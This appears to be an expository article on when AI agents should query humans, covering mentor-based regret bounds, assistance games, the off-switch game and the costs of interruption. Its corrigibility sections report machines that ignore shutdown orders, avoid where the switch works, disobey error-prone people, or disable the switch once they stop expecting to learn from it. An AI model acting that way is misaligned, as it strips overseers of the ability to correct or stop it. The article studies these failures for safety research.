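An assistant asked to free disk space can avoid disaster by never deleting anything, but then it fails at its task. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, in a paper revised in 2026, extend the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward. The agent acts in an MDP with infinitely many possible states, some of which it can never leave, and nobody resets it. Regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state. If the agent goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven, regret therefore grows with every step the agent spends in Hell.

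The proof uses three *reductions*, each of which turns a method for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. It starts with any standard learner that sees the right answer after every step. If the learner sees the answer on only k randomly chosen steps out of T, its mistakes grow by a factor of at most about T/k. With a million steps and one dimension, the paper's choice of k is about 32,000, or one step in 32, so a learner that makes at most 10 mistakes when it sees every answer would make at most about 320.

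The distance check then makes this learner avoid catastrophe. In this example, the agent follows the learner only when the current state is within 0.001 of a relevant past query. If L is 1, the 320 mistakes add up to a risk of at most 0.32. The check requires some further queries in unfamiliar states.

The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and counts any drift away from the states the mentor would reach as a "catastrophe". The agent never sees payoffs, so its guarantee must hold for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, including those that make doing nothing catastrophic. An agent that always left folders alone would not meet this guarantee, and an agent that does meet it must stay close to the mentor. If its total risk of drifting is 0.32, it loses at most about 0.32 × 1,000,000 = 320,000 of a possible 1,000,000 in reward.

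That is a poor guarantee, but it improves with the length of the run. Over a trillion steps, the same calculation gives a risk of 0.01, with random queries on only 0.1% of steps. In general, regret and the number of queries are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Previously known regret guarantees for agents that ask for help in such MDPs required a finite number of states, so that the agent could eventually ask about every one.

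The revised algorithm also reduces the query bound but increases the regret bound in the original problem of avoiding catastrophe. Over a million steps, the power of T in the query bound drops from 100,000 to about 32,000 with one dimension, and from 720,000 to 534,000 with ten. The regret factor for one dimension rises from 0.01 to 0.03.

### When there is nobody to ask

A mentor may be too expensive or may not be available in time. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) considers an agent that has no mentor but can always *abstain*. At each step it either abstains, for a reward of exactly 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work on familiar inputs, and as inputs become less familiar, its reward can change by at most L per unit of distance.

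Abstaining is safe but teaches the agent nothing, so it must sometimes commit to learn where committing is worthwhile. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough to make the average distance from familiar inputs infinite. Even a cautious agent can fail if every input is at distance T from the familiar ones. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose about LT at once, and the agent has no safe way to find out which. This is the Heaven or Hell problem again, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

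Their algorithm treats inputs within a distance of ln T as safe enough to learn from, where T is the number of steps. For a million steps this distance is about 14, so one attempt loses at most about 14L, which is a large loss but recoverable over a run that long. The agent divides this trusted region into small cells and commits in each one until the evidence shows that committing there loses on average. It always abstains outside the region.

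If the inputs come from a fixed distribution, regret is sublinear. It is of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1), plus the number of steps on which the input lies outside the region. Because of the logarithmic factor, even in one dimension the bound doesn't improve on never committing until the run exceeds about 25 million steps.

This approach needs an action that is always harmless. Leaving a folder alone is usually harmless, but a surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation, and a driverless car can't safely stop responding to the road. When stopping is dangerous, the agent still needs a person who can take over.

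### How realistic are the assumptions?

Even an agent that learns to earn more reward than its mentor has no guarantee of being safer. If the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent with almost no regret has nearly the same chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to build the application. This requirement is weaker than it sounds in one respect, because a mentor only has to know one safe action, whereas, as Ebtekar and Cohen point out, an overseer who blocks dangerous actions has to recognise all of them. But they also warn that a mentor who takes over a situation that others have created may not know how to handle it, just as a driver who never gets into a skid may not know how to get out of one.

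The theorems also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy and answers every time. If each answer takes a minute, 100,000 answers take about 1,700 hours, and 720,000 answers take 12,000 hours, or roughly six years of full-time work. Few people would stay equally careful for that long. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) lets a learner correct an expert's answers instead of always obeying them, with regret of order √T log T. But it assumes bounded losses, so it offers no protection against one ruinous mistake made before the learner discovers the expert's weaknesses.

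The agent must also know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and Hedge must keep a weight for every candidate. For a million steps and one dimension, there can be up to 410,000 candidates under the theorem if the VC dimension is 1, and nearly 70 quadrillion if it is 3. Other algorithms may avoid this computational problem. A harder problem is knowing whether a real person's judgment fits any class that one could write down.

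Similarity is probably the most demanding assumption. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, which are likely to carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, local generalization would hold only under a description that put the two far apart. Similarly, two backup folders may have nearly the same name, size and date, while one holds the only copy of somebody's accounts. The agent needs only a measure of how far each new input is from past ones, not the whole description. But the proofs require that measure to be perfect, and detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem. If the assumption were dropped and nothing replaced it, a single mistake could be fatal, and avoiding all mistakes is impossible even for classes of policies that are otherwise learnable.

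Describing inputs in more detail makes it easier to tell dangerous ones from safe ones, but it adds dimensions, and the number of queries needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025), which studies when to ask an expert and when to guess, represents each user's request as a point in the kind of space that text-embedding models use, which often has hundreds of dimensions. With 100 dimensions, the bound of Plaut, Zhu and Russell allows queries on about 97% of a million steps. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues expect a record of past decisions to help considerably, because their agent starts with no knowledge and has to cover the entire space by asking.

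## What if the agent does not know what the person wants?

In the folder example, the assistant knew that freeing the space was worth 10 and that losing a wanted folder was worth −100. A real assistant would have to guess these values, because they depend on the owner's preferences and few people can write down everything they care about. It could therefore ask about those preferences too. Under certain conditions, its uncertainty about them also gives it a reason to let the owner stop it.

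### A shared goal that only one player knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the *assistance game* as an MDP with two players, a person and a machine. At every step, both see the state, each picks an action, and both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the machine starts with only a prior over its possible values.

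Since the players share the reward, the machine learns and the person teaches whenever doing so raises the reward, without being programmed or told to. In one of the paper's examples, the two make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The person first makes two items, and the machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If the person chose as if working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The machine would infer that θ is above a half and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.04, but a machine that takes this as a signal that θ is close to a half will make 50 of each, worth 50.

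Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies is equivalent to solving a POMDP in which θ is part of the hidden state. The machine needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ. The Bellman equation for queries therefore still applies and is still hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work had handled at most about ten possible values of the reward parameters, while its method works in a Minecraft building task with about 10^400 possible goals.

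Two papers from July 2026 make other versions tractable. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives exact solutions for games in which a single step can resolve the machine's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient algorithms for a person and a machine to learn to cooperate over T rounds. The pair's regret, measured against about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best achievable reward, is of order T^(3/4). It falls to order √T if they agree beforehand on how the machine should respond to each sequence of the person's actions.

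### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known assistance game, in which a machine can ask only one question. The machine has a plan that is worth U to the person, but it is unsure of U. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the machine off.

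A machine that doesn't wait gets max(E[U], 0), the better of its two other options. A rational person who knows U allows the plan only if U is positive, so waiting gives E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from waiting is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is the value of information from the person's judgment. The person reveals only whether U is positive, but that is all the agent needs to know to choose between acting and not acting, so the gain equals the EVPI. In the folder example, it is 5, as before.

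Like the value of any free answer, the gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine is unsure whether U is positive or negative. The machine has no reason to resist the switch, because it expects the person to press it only when the plan is bad. But it should protect itself against a lightning strike that might switch it off, because lightning is as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one.

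Suppose the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If μ is positive, the gain is σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The table uses μ = 1.

| Standard deviation | Chance that the plan does harm | Gain from letting the person decide |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 1.15 |
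| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |

If queries are free, the machine should ask in every row. If a query costs 0.1, it should stop asking once the standard deviation falls below about 1.07, when there is still a 17% chance that the person would have objected. If a query costs 0.01, it should stop below about 0.58, when the chance is 4%.

These thresholds depend heavily on the shape of the belief, because a normal distribution makes large losses extremely unlikely. If the machine in the last row also assigned a one-in-a-thousand chance to the plan losing 100, asking would be worth about 0.104 instead of 0.004.

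Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove that once messages have a cost, a machine with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They also simulated machines that learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons. In 1,000 runs, the machine that kept only its best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred, while machines that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

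Benavoli and colleagues count any failure to defer as disabling the off switch. In practice the two differ, since an assistant that deletes a folder without asking may still stop when the owner tells it to. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, by Freedman and Gleave, makes this distinction with a household robot that asks whether to shut down before picking up each mug. That robot would be safe but practically useless, and people would prefer one that asked only when it had real doubts.

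A designer could make a machine ask more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes the machine less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. For example, suppose the correct standard deviation is 0.5 and the query cost is 0.1, but the designer sets the standard deviation to 2. The machine will ask every time and lose about 0.096 on each question.

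### People who err, and machines that know more

The theorem covers a single free question to a person who never errs and who knows everything relevant that the machine knows. It can fail if any of these conditions is not met.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. They model errors by assuming that the person approves a plan with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). If β is close to 0, the person almost never errs, and if it is very large, they might as well toss a coin. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive the exact condition for a normal belief. The machine should let the person decide only if

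|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, the machine should defer only if β is at most 2. A person with a β of 2 approves a plan that loses 2 about 27% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.5 instead, the limit on β falls to 0.125, so the machine shouldn't defer to anyone whose chance of approving a plan that loses 0.5 is above about 1.8%.

A free answer can do harm here because the machine hands over the decision. If it treated the person's verdict as evidence and made the decision itself, a noisy verdict could not lower its expected utility, but it would sometimes overrule the person. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that does this. The paper proves that the best such robot has at least as much expected utility as one that always obeys, and that the best such robot will always obey only if the person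 is perfectly rational. The more a person errs, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, though it also learns the person's preferences more slowly.

In the folder example, suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody wants the folder, and the forgetful owner, who is right 90% of the time, says to keep it. The chance rises to 1 in 12, but deleting the folder is still worth 0.83 on average. So the best robot deletes it, and one time in twelve it destroys something a person wanted after being told not to. Few owners would accept that risk for an average gain of 0.83, which suggests that the payoffs leave out how much people mind being overruled by a machine.

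Repeated rounds cause another problem. Freedman and Gleave describe a game of 100 rounds in which one action is worth −1 and another is worth 1. The machine proposes the first action, and the person tells it to shut down. It should stay on, because it can propose the second action in the next round and may earn 1 in each remaining round. The remedy is to let the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down". A rational person would then say "shut down" only if no other action were worth trying.

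The machine may also know things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that also involves deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has a piece of code and knows which version the code suits. The four combinations of the version the computer runs and the version the code suits are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

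| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "shall I run it?", a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative, and a person with version 2.0 should agree. Always asking is worth 1 on average. Even though the person is perfectly rational, they benefit more if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which is worth 1.75 on average.

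Giving the person better information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions, if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks. If the person sees the whole number, the assistant runs one kind of code without asking. The total value rises from 1 to 1.33, but the person makes fewer decisions.

Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can tell the person everything it has observed. In the original example, the assistant could ask "This code is for version 1.0. Shall I run it?" Asking every time would then be worth 2 before query costs, and would beat running the older code without asking only if each query cost less than 0.5. But a partial explanation may not help. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which allowing the assistant one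 more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

Finally, Agrawal and colleagues show that two machines that each defer when alone will also defer as a pair if the values of their plans add together, but may not otherwise. Suppose each machine has a plan with a mean value of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the person's β is 1. Each machine defers when alone, because 1 is below the limit of 2. Now suppose that carrying out both plans is worth 5 more than the sum of their separate values. If one machine goes ahead, the other's plan is worth 6 on average, which is above the limit, so it goes ahead too.

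### When the theorem holds but offers no protection

The theorem is about what the machine itself expects, so it still holds when the machine has the wrong model of the person. But people need an off switch most when something is wrong with the machine, and its model may be part of what is wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an alternative worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, in which case the machine calculates the plan's value as 2 + 52θ.

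A machine with this error estimates that the plan is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so no order changes what it does, and it calculates that the person's judgment is worth exactly zero. In the 5% of cases where the error is present and θ is 1, the machine causes a loss of 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, which outweighs everything else because the payoff is never more than 2. Adding a shutdown command worth 0 doesn't help, because the machine ignores that too.

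If the programmers instead build in obedience to the shutdown command, the person can order the safe alternative and shut the machine down if it disobeys. This has an average value of 0.9. But a faulty machine that can avoid the places where the command works will do so. Carey considers giving the machine as much reward for shutting down as it expects from continuing. This works if the detour reduces the machine's reward by 0.01 and fails if the detour increases it by 0.01. Carey concludes that the switch should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the machine's entire prior and reward function being right.

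Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys too little when its model leaves out something the person cares about, and obeys more when its model includes irrelevant features. Suppose the owner must keep some folders for legal reasons, but the assistant's model includes only their age and size. An order to keep a large old folder will look like a mistake. They recommend erring on the side of a more complex model. They also suggest checking whether the robot obeys the first order. A robot that uses the preferences that best explain the person's orders, without a prior, should nearly always do so, and if it doesn't, its model is probably missing something.

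The machine also has less reason to defer as it learns. If it watches the person until the standard deviation of its belief about U falls from 2 to 0.5, the value of their judgment drops from 0.40 to 0.004. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the off switch is the machine's only source of information about U in their game. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself.

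Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a dispute between Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, and CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Its example is a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only of the colour. The machine has a reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but no reason to ask whether they want paperclips.

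One reply is that a machine that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correcting. Gleave accepts that this may be true, but points out that the machine may have become certain of something false. If it is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream, it may attribute their request for chocolate to a bias. Fully updated deference is therefore dangerous mainly in combination with Carey's problem. A designer can't avoid fully updated deference by giving the machine doubts that no evidence could resolve, because the machine would then learn nothing from the person and would act on the average of the possibilities. The person's judgment is useful to the machine only while it is informative, and informative judgments gradually remove the machine's doubt.

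*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games assume the person has a utility function. They allow for uncertainty about which function it is, but not for the possibility that there is none, for example because some of the person's values can't be compared. Benavoli and colleagues partly address this by modeling the person as having several utility functions at once. In their model, an uncertain machine still never has a clearly better option than deferring to a rational person, but it often can't rank its options at all.

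Some researchers have therefore stopped relying on uncertainty to produce deference. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference and preserving the off switch above the task, so no gain on the task can outweigh them. It also proves that a machine can respond to correction without doing good, and vice versa. *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses only when to use a limited amount of human oversight, without trying to infer preferences.

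Freedman and Gleave are more optimistic about assistance games than the objections might suggest. In their examples, a machine that fails to shut down usually pauses or does something cautious, and is unlikely to carry out the plan the person just rejected. They propose treating deference as a matter of degree. But their examples rely on the machine's model being right, so they don't answer Carey.

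### Choosing a question about preferences

When a machine has many possible plans, it must also decide what to ask. The EVSI formula still works if θ replaces the state and whole policies replace actions. Cohn showed that one of the best questions in this setting asks the person to choose among k plans, and Viappiani and Boutilier proved a closely related result for systems that recommend products. The off-switch game is the case where k = 2 and the plans are the proposal and doing nothing.

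This approach needs a prior over what the person wants, but *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) needs only a range of possible rewards. For each policy, it finds the *maximum regret*, the most the policy could fall short of the best one under any reward in the range. The machine follows the policy with the lowest maximum regret, a rule called *minimax regret*. A simple way to choose questions is to take the reward with the widest range and ask whether it lies in the upper or lower half. In the paper's tests, policies chosen by minimax regret had much lower true regret than policies chosen to maximize worst-case reward.

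Zhang, Durfee and Singh applied minimax regret to the problem of avoiding side effects, in which the agent may change only what the user has permitted. Suppose the assistant can free 3 units of space by deleting logs, which the owner allows. It could free 8 by moving the photos to a slower disk or 10 by clearing a cache, but it doesn't know whether the owner would mind either one. It can choose only one of the three actions and ask only one question.

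| Question | Maximum regret after the reply | Value of information if the owner probably allows moving the photos (90%) but not clearing the cache (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | |
| May I clear the cache? | 5 | 0.7 |
| May I move the photos? | 7 | 4.5 |

Minimax regret favours asking about the cache, because the agent could still miss the 10 after a "no" about the photos. But with the probabilities in the last column, asking about the photos is worth over six times as much. Minimax regret therefore makes sense when nobody can justify a probability, but otherwise it wastes questions.

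The agent can also use maximum regret to decide when to stop asking. No answer can gain more than the regret it removes, so if the maximum regret is below the query cost, no further question is worth asking. Here, if the owner says no to clearing the cache, the assistant could still gain up to 5 by asking about the photos, so it should certainly stop if a query costs 6.

### A test that needs no numbers

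Sometimes a diagram is enough to show that a question has no value. In a *causal influence diagram*, each variable is a node, and arrows show what influences what. One node is the agent's decision, and others are its utilities. An arrow from a variable to the decision means the agent sees that variable before it acts. Everitt and colleagues' *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a proven test for which variables can have a positive value of information in a diagram with one decision.

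The test considers only variables that the decision does not influence. Learning such a variable can have value if the variable is still connected to a utility that the decision affects, once we hold fixed the decision and everything else the agent sees. A variable that the agent sees blocks any path through it, unless two arrows on the path point into it, in which case seeing it opens the path. For example, whether a colleague swapped two folders' names may be independent of whether the folder was originally wanted, but the two become connected once the agent learns whether the folder is wanted now.

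Asking which colleague made the folder fails the test whatever the probabilities and stakes, because the answer has no connection to the assistant's payoff. Asking about Ana's possible name swap passes. Her answer alone was worth nothing in the earlier example, but it would have been worth something with other probabilities. The test is *sound and complete*, meaning that a variable passes exactly when some choice of probabilities and stakes would give it value.

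The diagram also explains two ways a machine can lose its reason to consult a person. If designers give it a fixed objective, no arrow runs from what the person wants to the machine's utility, so the person's judgment about what they want is irrelevant to it. If the machine already sees θ, that observation blocks the path from the person's judgment to the utility. Carey's faulty machine still passes the test, because its diagram is correct and only the sign of a number is wrong. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the method requires the causal structure to be known and can't compare the strength of incentives, so it can rule out a question but can't show that one is worth its cost.

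## What does a question cost the person who is asked?

So far the query cost c has been given, but in practice somebody has to estimate it. It has several parts. The person must stop what they are doing, read the question, answer it and find their place again. The agent may lose time while it waits. Each question can also leave the person less able, or less willing, to answer the next one well.

### Reading and answering

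Counting questions is the simplest measure, but two questions can cause very different amounts of work. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives every question one unit, then adds up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable. A language model does the scoring. For example, asking a shopper to confirm their only order is avoidable, but asking them to approve a replacement for it is not, because only the shopper can approve it.

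Human judges compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When they thought one took more effort, that conversation had the higher score 75% of the time. The score therefore captures something that the number of questions doesn't, but nobody has converted it into minutes or money.

The same researchers limited eight language models to between one and three questions per customer-service task. This cut the attention cost by 36% to 73%, while the models still earned 86% to 94% of their reward with unlimited questions. Most questions beyond the limit evidently added little reward. The users were simulated, so the experiment could not show whether real users would get tired or annoyed.

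### Interrupting other work

The cost also depends on what the question interrupts. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to add meetings to the calendar. It estimated the probability that the user wanted this and used the estimate to choose between doing nothing, asking, and going ahead.

Suppose that wanted help is worth 10, an unwanted calendar window costs 5, and a question costs 1. If p is the probability that the user wants help, doing nothing is worth 0, asking is worth 10p − 1, and going ahead without asking is worth 15p − 5. The program should ask if p is between 10% and 80%. If the user is busy and a question costs 3, the range narrows to 30–40%, and above a cost of about 3.3 the program should never ask. LookOut also limited the damage from badly timed questions. If the user didn't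 reply, it waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then showed an apology and disappeared.

Researchers have estimated the cost of an interruption by asking people what they would pay to avoid it. *Bayesphone*, a system for handling phone calls, had users say how many dollars they would pay to avoid a ringing phone when the cost of interruption was high, medium or low. A program that doesn't know how busy the user is can average these values, weighted by their probabilities. If they are $10, $2 and $0.25, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, an interruption costs about $2.73 on average. If the user is certain to be free in an hour, when an interruption would cost $0.25, waiting saves about $2.48, so the program should interrupt now only if an hour's delay would cost more than that.

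An interruption is also wasted if the person doesn't know the answer. Sarne and Grosz (2007), in *Estimating Information Value in Collaborative Multi-Agent Planning Systems*, studied programs that schedule the work of teams in emergencies. Their program multiplies the value of the information by the probability that the team leader has it, and interrupts only if the result exceeds the cost of interrupting. If the information is worth 10 and the leader has a 30% chance of knowing it, the program asks only if the cost is below 3.

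These programs will learn how a task turned out when it ends, so a question is worth only what they gain by finding out sooner. Suppose a fire crew is ventilating a burning building and its leader can already tell that the ventilation will fail. Asking the leader is useful only if the answer would lead other crews to change their plans now instead of carrying on until the task ended.

To calculate the value of the information, the program takes each possible outcome and compares the best schedule if it receives the outcome now with the best schedule if it receives it later. With three possible durations and five levels of quality, this requires 33 calls to the scheduler, which is slow. The program can save calls by skipping outcomes that would not change the schedule. Sarne and Grosz (2013), in *Determining the Value of Information for Collaborative Multi-Agent Planning*, save more by stopping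 the calculation as soon as it is clear whether the value exceeds the cost.

In the 2007 simulations, many interruptions left the plan unchanged and so lowered the team's score. The rest raised it by much more, so the overall effect was positive. An agent that never interrupts anyone needlessly therefore probably asks too rarely.

### People who are out or mistaken

*Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) models the occupants of an office building as sources of information for a lost robot. Each person has a location, a probability of being available, a probability of being right, and a cost of being asked. The robot can ask only the person at its current location. An unanswered question has no cost in the model, because the researchers assume that a person who doesn't respond wasn't bothered.

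The value of asking depends on whether unanswered questions also have a cost. Let V be the value of an answer, α the chance of getting one, and c the cost to the person asked. If only answered questions have a cost, asking is worth α(V − c), so when V exceeds c, a low α makes asking less useful but never makes it a mistake. If every attempt costs c, as when a notification distracts somebody who then ignores it, asking is worth αV − c, which is negative when α is low enough. With V = 5, c = 2 and α = 0.3, the first formula gives 0.9 and the second gives −0.5.

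Availability can also affect where the robot should go. In the paper's test problem, the robot heads for one of two places, and 25% of the time it ends up in the other without realising. The correct next move depends on where it is, and earns 10 if right and −10 if wrong. There is a person in each place who can tell the robot where it is, at a cost of 1. One is available 70% of the time and the other 40%. If both are always right, the possible plans have these values:

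| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never ask | 5.0 |
| Head for the person who is available 70% of the time, then ask | 6.4 |
| Head for the person who is available 40% of the time, then ask | 8.0 |

The robot does better to head for the person who is less often available, because if it gets there, its next move will be right even without an answer. It needs help when it ends up in the other place, where the more available person is. If the two people are right less than about 68% of the time, the robot is better off not asking.

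In a larger test, Rosenthal and colleagues used a survey of 78 offices in their building. Their planner chose a longer route to a laboratory because more people along it were likely to be in their offices.

Unlike a noisy sensor, a person gives the same answer when asked again. It is also hard to learn who is reliable. When nobody replies, a lost robot doesn't know which person failed to answer, so it has to count the missing reply partly against each person it might have been asking. In one test, the estimates of availability were 67% and 41%, close to the true 70% and 40%, but reaching them took thousands of runs.

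### Waiting for the answer

Waiting for an answer delays the agent's task. In Wang and colleagues' model, the person is available in each period with probability a, so the average wait is 1/a periods. Someone who is available a quarter of the time therefore adds about four periods of delay.

Delay costs less when the agent has other work to do. Suppose an agent can search old records at a cost of 0.1, with a 50% chance of finding the answer. Notifying the person, getting an answer and each period of delay cost 1 apiece, and the person is available half the time. An agent with no other work should search first and ask only if the search fails. An agent with one period of other work left should ask at once, because the person may answer while it works. Asking at once then has the lower total cost, even though it raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Judging agents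 by how rarely they ask would therefore favor the policy with the higher total cost.

### How a limit becomes a price

When a person spends time on one agent's question, other agents can't use that time. Suppose three agents each have one question a day for the same person, who has time to answer only two. The time each answer takes is valued at 1, and the table shows what the answers are worth before subtracting it.

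| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Tuesday | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Every answer is worth more than 1, so agents that consider only their own tasks will submit all six questions. On Monday the person should answer A and B, for a net gain of 19. If the person answers two questions at random, the average gain is 16.7.

An extra price λ produces the right choice without anybody having to compare the questions. Let vᵢ be the value of answer i, and let xᵢ be 1 if the agent asks and 0 if it doesn't. The aim is to maximise Σ(vᵢ − c)xᵢ with at most k answers. Charging λ for each answer changes this to

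Σ(vᵢ − c − λ)xᵢ + λk

Each term now involves only one agent, so each agent can decide for itself. It should ask when the answer it would receive is worth more than c + λ. With any λ between 6 and 8, A and B ask on Monday and C does not.

This λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, or *shadow price*, and measures what the person's time is worth at the margin. Losing the second answer on Monday would reduce the total value by 8, and having time for a third would add 6. With many small questions, these two figures would converge, and λ would equal the net value of the last question the person has time for. *CLAUSE* (2025) states the general result for a program that searches a database under several limits at once. Each limit has its own multiplier, which equals the improvement from relaxing that limit slightly.

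On Tuesday the price falls to between 1 and 2 because the questions matter less. If the person could instead give four answers at any time over the two days, they should answer all three of Monday's questions and only A's on Tuesday. This raises the total net gain from 25 to 29, and a single λ between 2 and 4 works for both days. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that one shared limit is equivalent to one constant price. That paper limits how often a language model needlessly refuses a request, but the same argument applies to questions.

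A constant c is therefore reasonable if the agents share one pool of time and every answer takes equally long. If each day has its own limit, each day needs its own λ, and a question that takes twice as long to answer should have a penalty of 2λ. If nobody knows the values in advance, a designer can raise λ when the agents ask too much and lower it when the person has time to spare.

The value of answering one agent may depend on who else is waiting. Wang and colleagues give an example with a person who is always available. Task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in its records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, they should answer B first while A's agent searches, because that agent will probably find its answer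 and leave the person free for C. A method that scores each task separately would rank A and B the same way in both cases, so it would get one of them wrong.

When agents share a person, it can also become worthwhile for an agent to search harder before asking. In one of the paper's tests, a search costs 1.5 and succeeds 24% of the time. Success saves an answer fee of 0.5 and an average wait of four periods at 1 each, so to a single agent the search is worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, less than it costs. If a second agent is also waiting, success saves it four periods too, which raises the search's value to 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04, so the first agent should search.

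Wang and colleagues' method accounts for these effects by calculating how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In their simulations, the method cut costs by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48, compared with agents that ignored other agents' need for the person.

### When people get tired

A shadow price accounts for the time a question takes, but a question can also make later answers worse. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, over three times the usual number. Their system, FALCON, decides whether a program or an expert should classify each image, and counts how many the expert has already classified. In one version, the expert's accuracy starts at 80%, rises to 95% with practice, then falls towards 50%. During training,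 the system adjusts a multiplier to keep the expert's share of the work within set limits.

FALCON was more accurate than methods that assume an expert who never tires. This is expected, because the simulated experts tired in the way the paper assumes. The fatigue curves are based on psychological research, but the researchers did not measure them on people doing these tasks.

The folder example shows how much fatigue can matter. Suppose there are 40 unrelated folders like the original, and the forgetful owner's accuracy starts at 90% and falls by one percentage point with every answer. Each question costs 0.5. The first answer is worth 3.55, and each later one is worth 0.145 less than the one before.

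The assistant should ask about 22 folders and delete the rest without asking, for a gain of about 34 over never asking. If it assumes that the owner's accuracy stays at 90% however many questions it asks, it will ask about all 40 and gain only about 9. After 25 answers, the owner is so unreliable that following the replies is worse than deleting every folder.

In the better plan, the first question lowers the value of each of 21 later answers by 0.145. Adding the direct cost of 0.5 brings its full cost to about 3.5, or seven times the direct cost. The last question costs only 0.5 because no answers come after it. If an agent asks about trivial matters in the morning, the person may not be alert enough to answer an important question in the afternoon.

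People also recover from interruptions. Robin Cohen and colleagues at the University of Waterloo modelled this in the 2000s with a "bother cost" that grows with each interruption and fades over time. Suppose each question adds 1 to the bother cost of later questions, and this addition halves every hour. After three questions in quick succession, an immediate fourth has an extra bother cost of 3. If the first three came at nine, ten and eleven o'clock, a fourth at noon has an extra bother cost of only 0.875.

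### Approving without reading

Many software agents ask for permission before they run a command, and people may stop reading these requests if there are too many. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone is little evidence that they have stopped reading, because most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users don't approve everything, since they reject 39% of the plans that the program shows them.

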